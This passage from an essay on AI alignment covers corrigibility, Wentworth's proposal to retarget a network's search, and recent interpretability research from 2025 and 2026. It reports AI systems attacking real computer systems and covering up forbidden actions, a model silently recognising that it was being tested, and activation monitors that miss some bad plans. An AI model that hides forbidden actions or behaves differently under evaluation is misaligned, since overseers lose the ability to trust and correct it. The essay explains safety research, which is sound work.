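Wentworth accepts that retargeting the search isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. He would like a target for which small errors do less harm, such as corrigibility, which roughly means a willingness to let people correct the system. If the engineers made a small mistake, the system would help them fix it. This only reduces the problem, because the system's concept of corrigibility would still have to stay accurate when the system searches hard for ways to satisfy it. The objection is weaker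 for systems of moderate ability, which search less thoroughly.

### The state of interpretability

Retargeting the search requires a detailed understanding of how a network makes decisions, and two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking one. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had worked mainly on explaining networks fully by decomposing them into understandable parts, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

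One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what the models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was going on inside the models at the time.

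The new tools are better at reading concepts than at explaining how a network computes with them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. They used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't mentioned it. They checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

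The copy that turns words into activations is relevant to Wentworth's proposal because engineers who want to compose a target need to translate in that direction. But an activation that represents "what the user intends" isn't a goal until some process in the network pursues it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another improved tool, which more reliably identifies the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, but identifying a concept doesn't make it a goal either.

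Some researchers are still pursuing the more ambitious project. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that flaws in the model's design and weak tools caused most of this confusion. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer seemed interpretable at first, but 99% to 100% of them are interpretable after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for the largest language models, finding their concepts will be much easier, and following how they use those concepts may be too.

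Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that misses one bad plan in ten can still be useful. Retargeting the search requires much more accuracy, because a system with a slightly wrong target would pursue that target in every plan it makes.
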